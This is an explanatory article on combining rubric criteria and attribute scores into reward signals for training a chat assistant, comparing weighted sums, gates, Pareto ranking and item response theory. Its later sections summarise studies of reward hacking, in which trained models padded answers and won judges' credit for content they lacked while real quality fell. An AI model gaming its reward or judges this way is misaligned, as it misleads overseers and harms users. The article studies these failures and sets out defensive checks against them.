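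Regressing overall liking on attribute scores gives the weights directly. *Mealiness and Aroma Drive a Non-Linear Preference Curve for ‘Annurca’ PGI Apples* did this with seven attributes. On standardised scales, aroma had the largest weight (0.62), followed by juiciness (0.46), crunchiness (0.29) and sweetness (0.27). Mealiness had a weight of −0.36, and hardness and sourness had no significant effect. Together the attributes explained 47% of the variation in liking.

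The company can do the same with its customers' choices between pairs of replies. It replaces the single reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of differences:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄)

Here d is Reply A's score minus Reply B's score on one attribute, and the weights w are whatever values best predict the choices. Suppose the fitted weights and the panel's scores (from 0 to 4) are:

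| Attribute | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulaic opening | −0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Repetition of the user's words | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Match of register | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Variation in sentence length | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 1.7, and sigmoid(1.7) is about 0.85, so the model predicts that about 85% of customers will find Reply A more natural.

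These weights depend on the replies in the data, because the regression can't measure the influence of an attribute that hardly varies. *Consumer Profile and Drivers Influencing Consumer Behavior towards Fondillón*, a wine study, reports that having five samples limited its conclusions. When attributes rise and fall together, the regression also can't show which of them people were responding to.

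One set of weights may not suit everyone either. *Sensory perception and consumer acceptance of commercial and salt-reduced potato crisps* found three groups of consumers: 46% preferred crispier crisps, 23% liked salt and potato flavour, and 31% disliked oily aromas and earthy flavours. *Descriptive sensory analysis and consumer preferences of bean sauces* found attributes that significantly predicted preferences for only one of its three groups. The company should therefore look for groups before it averages weights across people.

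A weighted sum also assumes that more of a desirable attribute is always better. The apple study's title refers to a non-linear preference curve, and preferences for chat replies probably follow such curves too. Customers may like some variation in sentence length, but an assistant trained to maximise it could alternate one-word sentences with forty-word ones. Adding a squared term lets the reward peak in the middle of the scale.

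### The weighted sum and what it can hide

Developers who train on rubrics usually set the weights in advance. A judge model checks each criterion, and the standard reward is a normalised weighted sum:

reward = Σ w_i × s_i / Σ w_i

where s_i is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. Some versions allow partial scores or subtract points for faults.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, point out two advantages of combining scores on separate criteria into one reward. The model can learn from partly right answers because they earn partial credit, and the judge's errors tend to cancel out if they are independent. How much they cancel depends on the effective number of criteria, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each criterion. This equals the actual number only when the weights are equal.

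Bhattarai's team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rubrics derived from scientific documents. It earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out questions and also improved on four reasoning benchmarks. The benchmark gains are better evidence because the held-out questions were scored with the same kind of rubric used in training.

A weighted sum can fail when one criterion is vital. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the company gives a weight of 5 to stating the location and a weight of 1 to each of six courtesies, such as a greeting, an apology and an offer of further help. A reply with all six courtesies but no location scores 6/11, or 0.55, the same as a reply with only the location and a greeting. The unequal weights also mean that errors in the individual scores average out less, since the effective number of criteria is 11² / 31, or about 3.9 instead of 7.

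Raising the vital weight above 6 would rank every reply that gives the parcel's location above every reply that doesn't. But each courtesy would still raise the assistant's score, and if the assistant often can't find the parcel, adding courtesies is the easiest way to score higher.

Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence when the judge's scores are continuous. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus the average for those that don't. The criterion's actual influence is its weight times this gain. With equal weights, if the judge's score rises by 8 when an opening is original but by only 2 when the register matches, the originality of the opening has four times the influence of the register.

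One remedy is to rescale the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, the share of response groups that a small judge model ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise. Clipping extreme scores instead of rescaling raised the share to 77.2%. In a training experiment with three runs per method, a model scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, and 52.2 after training on clipped scores.

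Using the importance weights supplied with the rubrics lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings and raised it in four. This is weak evidence against importance weights, because the "correct" ranking ordered responses only by the number of criteria they met.

### Rules that limit compensation

A gate is the most direct way to protect a vital criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. The courteous reply without the parcel's location would score zero. But all failures get the same reward, so an assistant that never meets the criterion has nothing to learn from.

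Such rules need checking with examples. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to propose research ideas, aims to prioritize five primary criteria over four secondary ones. Its published formula counts only the primary criteria if an idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine. An idea that meets all nine criteria therefore scores 5, while one that fails two primary criteria but meets the other seven scores 7.

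*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead adjusts the criteria's scores before adding them up, using a graph of how the criteria depend on one another. A reply might then get little credit for explaining a delay clearly if it was about the wrong parcel.

**Criteria that must hold together.** *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sorts criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. If the criteria are independent, the incentive to improve one of them is

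incentive = the group's share of the total weight × the probability of meeting all its other criteria

Suppose a group contains a greeting, an apology and the parcel's location, which the assistant gets right 90%, 90% and 20% of the time. Getting the greeting right adds, on average, 0.9 × 0.2, or 18% of the group's weight. Getting the location right adds 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Under a weighted sum, each would add its own fixed weight regardless of the rest of the reply.

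**Pareto comparison.** A response is better in the Pareto sense if it meets every criterion that another response meets and at least one more. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give an example with three programs and three tests, where 1 is a pass:

- Program 1: (1, 1, 0)
- Program 2: (0, 0, 1)
- Program 3: (1, 0, 0)

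Program 1 beats Program 3. Program 2 can't be ranked against either, because it passes a test that they fail and fails one that they pass. Training then raises the probability of all the rankings in which Program 1 comes before Program 3, wherever Program 2 falls.

One of their experiments shows that a model can have a high average pass rate and still almost always fail one test. The model had to assemble a program that prints one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11, and a third for multiples of both. Partway through training, the version rewarded for its pass rate passed 98.07% of the 60 tests on average, but it had only a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33, the one number up to 60 that is a multiple of both. With Pareto comparisons, the chance was 99.28%. The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. On one set of instructions with several constraints, 61.3% of responses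 satisfied every constraint with Pareto comparisons, compared with 57.1% with the pass rate.

Pareto comparison works less well with long lists. If two responses each meet every one of K independent criteria half of the time, the probability that one beats the other is

2 × [(3/4)^K − (1/2)^K]

The chance of a clear win is 59% with three criteria, 25% with seven and 0.6% with twenty. Real criteria are often correlated, which makes clear wins more common, but Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns nothing from a group of responses with no clear wins. The method also can't treat any criterion as vital, so it can't rank a courteous reply that leaves out where the parcel is against a less courteous one that includes it.

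### Item response theory

Educational testers have long known that some exam questions reveal more about a student than others. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply their model to rubrics. It treats each criterion as an exam question and each response as a student with a hidden quality z. The probability that the response meets criterion j is

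P_j = Φ(a_j × (z − b_j))

where Φ is the same normal-curve function as in Thurstone's model. The difficulty b_j is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a_j is how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. With b at 0 and a at 2, raising quality from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability from 16% to 84%. With a at 0.5, it rises only from 40% to 60%.

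A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keeps learning from the judge's verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts. It is the value that maximises

Σ [G_j × log P_j + (1 − G_j) × log(1 − P_j)] − z² / (2σ²)

where G_j is 1 if the judge says the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The last term pulls the estimate towards an average quality of zero, and σ sets how strongly.

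Across four datasets, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the weighted sum. On two other models, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the method's effect on quality is unclear. The evidence that it can reduce the amount of judging is stronger. By choosing the most informative criteria to check, Yazdani and colleagues came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum's results while judging only half of the criteria.

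The main objection is that a criterion can separate responses well without being important. The model assumes all the criteria reflect one shared quality, so it gives little weight to a criterion unrelated to the rest, even if failing it is disastrous. If the judge's general impression of a response influences its verdicts on individual criteria (a halo effect), the criteria that best match that impression may well get the highest discrimination.

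The parcel example shows how far this can go. Suppose the location has a difficulty of 1, each courtesy has a difficulty of −1, and every discrimination and σ are 1. The rules then score the two replies as follows:

| Rule | All six courtesies, no location | Location and a greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weighted sum with the location as a gate | 0 | 0.55 |
| All seven criteria must hold together | 0 | 0 |
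| Pareto comparison | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| Item response theory | 0.44 | −0.97 |

Item response theory favours the reply that doesn't answer the question, because a reply that fails five easy criteria gets a low score even if it meets one hard criterion.

### Separate criteria or one overall score

The company could avoid choosing a formula by having a judge model read the whole list and give one overall score. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall scores with separate ones in two tasks, using two judge models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. It measured the judges' agreement with people by Kendall's tau.

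In the instruction-following task, three experts had judged five responses to each of 50 instructions. They gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about its parts. The judge models did the same under several conditions:

| How the judge model scored | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
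| All yes/no questions in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Each yes/no question in its own request | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Each question in its own request, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

The fall from 0.536 to 0.167 is weaker evidence against separate criteria than it appears, because asking GPT-4o each question in its own request raised the correlation to 0.464, closing four fifths of the gap. When the judges answered all the questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes".

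Huynh and colleagues suggest that the aggregation rule may also contribute to this gap, because the share of "yes" answers counts every question equally. But the rule can't explain much of the gap, because the low figures come from comparing the judge's and the experts' answers to the same separate questions, and any such rule would apply to both sets of answers.

Mismatched scales better explain the remaining difference. The notes on the results indicate that the researchers compared the experts' yes/no answers with the judge's probability of "yes", which can take any value. Tau can't reach 1 in this case because many pairs of expert answers are tied. Its maximum is the square root of the share of pairs that aren't tied, which is 0.71 if half of the answers are "yes" and 0.57 if 80% are. For a five-point scale used evenly, the maximum is 0.89. A correlation of 0.464 on yes/no questions may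 therefore be as good as 0.536 on overall scores, or better.

The aggregation rule matters when separate yes/no answers are used to predict the experts' overall scores. GPT-4o's own overall scores had a correlation of 0.536 with the experts'. The share of its "yes" answers had a correlation of 0.474 when it answered the questions in separate requests and 0.34 when it answered them in a single request. Counting the answers equally may have lowered the correlation by about 0.06, and fitted weights might recover some of that, but nobody tried them. Even the experts' own yes/no answers, counted equally, had a correlation of only 0.534 with their overall scores.

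The second task was scoring school essays, and the results were mixed. For one essay question, which had an unusually complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with people's at 0.437, while its scores for five separate attributes, with examples and context, correlated at 0.472 to 0.554. For another question, the overall score (0.695) did about as well as the best of four attribute scores (0.698). The researchers compared attribute scores with overall scores using the Pareto rule, under which a disagreement on any one attribute can change the result. The overall and attribute rubrics also covered different things, since only the attribute rubric counted spelling and grammar.

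How well people agreed made a larger difference than the rubric's format. In the instruction-following task, GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with the experts' at 0.792 when all three experts agreed, 0.559 when two agreed and 0.220 when none did.

### What optimisation does to the parts

All these comparisons use fixed sets of responses. A formula that ranked those well may fail on the responses a model writes while training on the reward.

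Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three checkers rejected.

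With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The mistakes were split about equally among three kinds. The judge credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, only implied the required content, or merely touched on the right topic.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. The three strong models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. After training, answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for accuracy. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% concerned errors or things to avoid.

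*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests how much of this damage comes from the way criteria are combined. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used a judge model to score its HealthBench answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

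| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the same criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with a failure clause | 35.0 | 36.8 |

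A failure clause names something that cancels a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Changing the formula recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 points lost, while changing the weights or shortening the answers recovered almost nothing. When told only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote a 10,900-character answer and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

Even with the best formula, over 60% of the loss remained. The researchers attribute this to the group scores still being added together. But a version with a single group (36.9) and the overall score did no better, even though they don't involve any adding. The remaining loss probably has more to do with what the criteria cover, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics mostly reward including things.

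The effect also varied by subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judge models that saw no rubric almost always chose the trained model's writing. Writing is the closest of these subjects to naturalness, so a weighted sum doesn't always harm abstract qualities.

A judge can give a response credit for content it doesn't contain. In *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a language model edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited responses, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. Some edits may have left traces of the content, but most probably did not. A chat judge could make the same mistake by crediting "We understand your concerns" as acknowledging a customer's mood when the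 reply never says what those concerns are.

One remedy is to have the judge give each criterion three scores, based on whether the response meets it, contains the required content and has evidence to support it. Only the lowest score counts. In single runs, removing these checks lowered the trained model's results by 1.2 points on a medical benchmark and 2.6 points on a dental one.

### Checks outside the reward

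In the medical experiments, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse, so the company needs a measure that the assistant isn't trained on. The simplest is to have customers compare replies from the new and old versions without seeing the attributes. If the average reward has gone up but customers prefer the old version in 116 of 200 comparisons, the company has a good reason to stop training, because 58% is more than two standard errors above an even split.

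Judge models are a poor substitute for this check because they can disagree widely. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model's science answers in 1.2% of pairs, and another did in 90.3%. The company should also check early in training. When the researchers repeated the medical training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

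A fall in customers' preference doesn't reveal its cause. The company can find out by having the panel score a sample of new replies, especially those with the highest rewards:

| Panel's attribute scores | Customers prefer | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than the reward model's | The old version | The reward model gives credit that the replies don't deserve | Retrain it on the panel's new scores |
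| Close to the reward model's | The old version | An attribute is missing, or the formula is wrong | Revise the lexicon and refit the weights |
| Close to the reward model's | The new version | None so far | Continue training |

To find a missing attribute, the panel can put its list aside and describe the new replies freely, as the coffee panel did. The new attribute will often be a flaw, such as padding, that was rare in the original samples.

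The company can also test a revised reward before training on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the sum by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A similar test on chat replies would take little time.

Revisions need their own check, because a panel that sees only the latest replies may come to accept their faults. Fan and Yoon accepted a reworded criterion only if it kept its original meaning and improved agreement with reference judgements on held-out responses. On HealthBench, their method changed 45% of the criteria during training and scored 13.0. A new model trained on the final rubric alone scored 9.0, less than a model trained in the ordinary way on the original rubric (10.6). These are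 single runs, but they suggest that a revised rubric suits the model whose mistakes prompted the revisions, so the company should keep revising its lexicon as the assistant changes. Each check needs new choices from customers, as in the completeness test.
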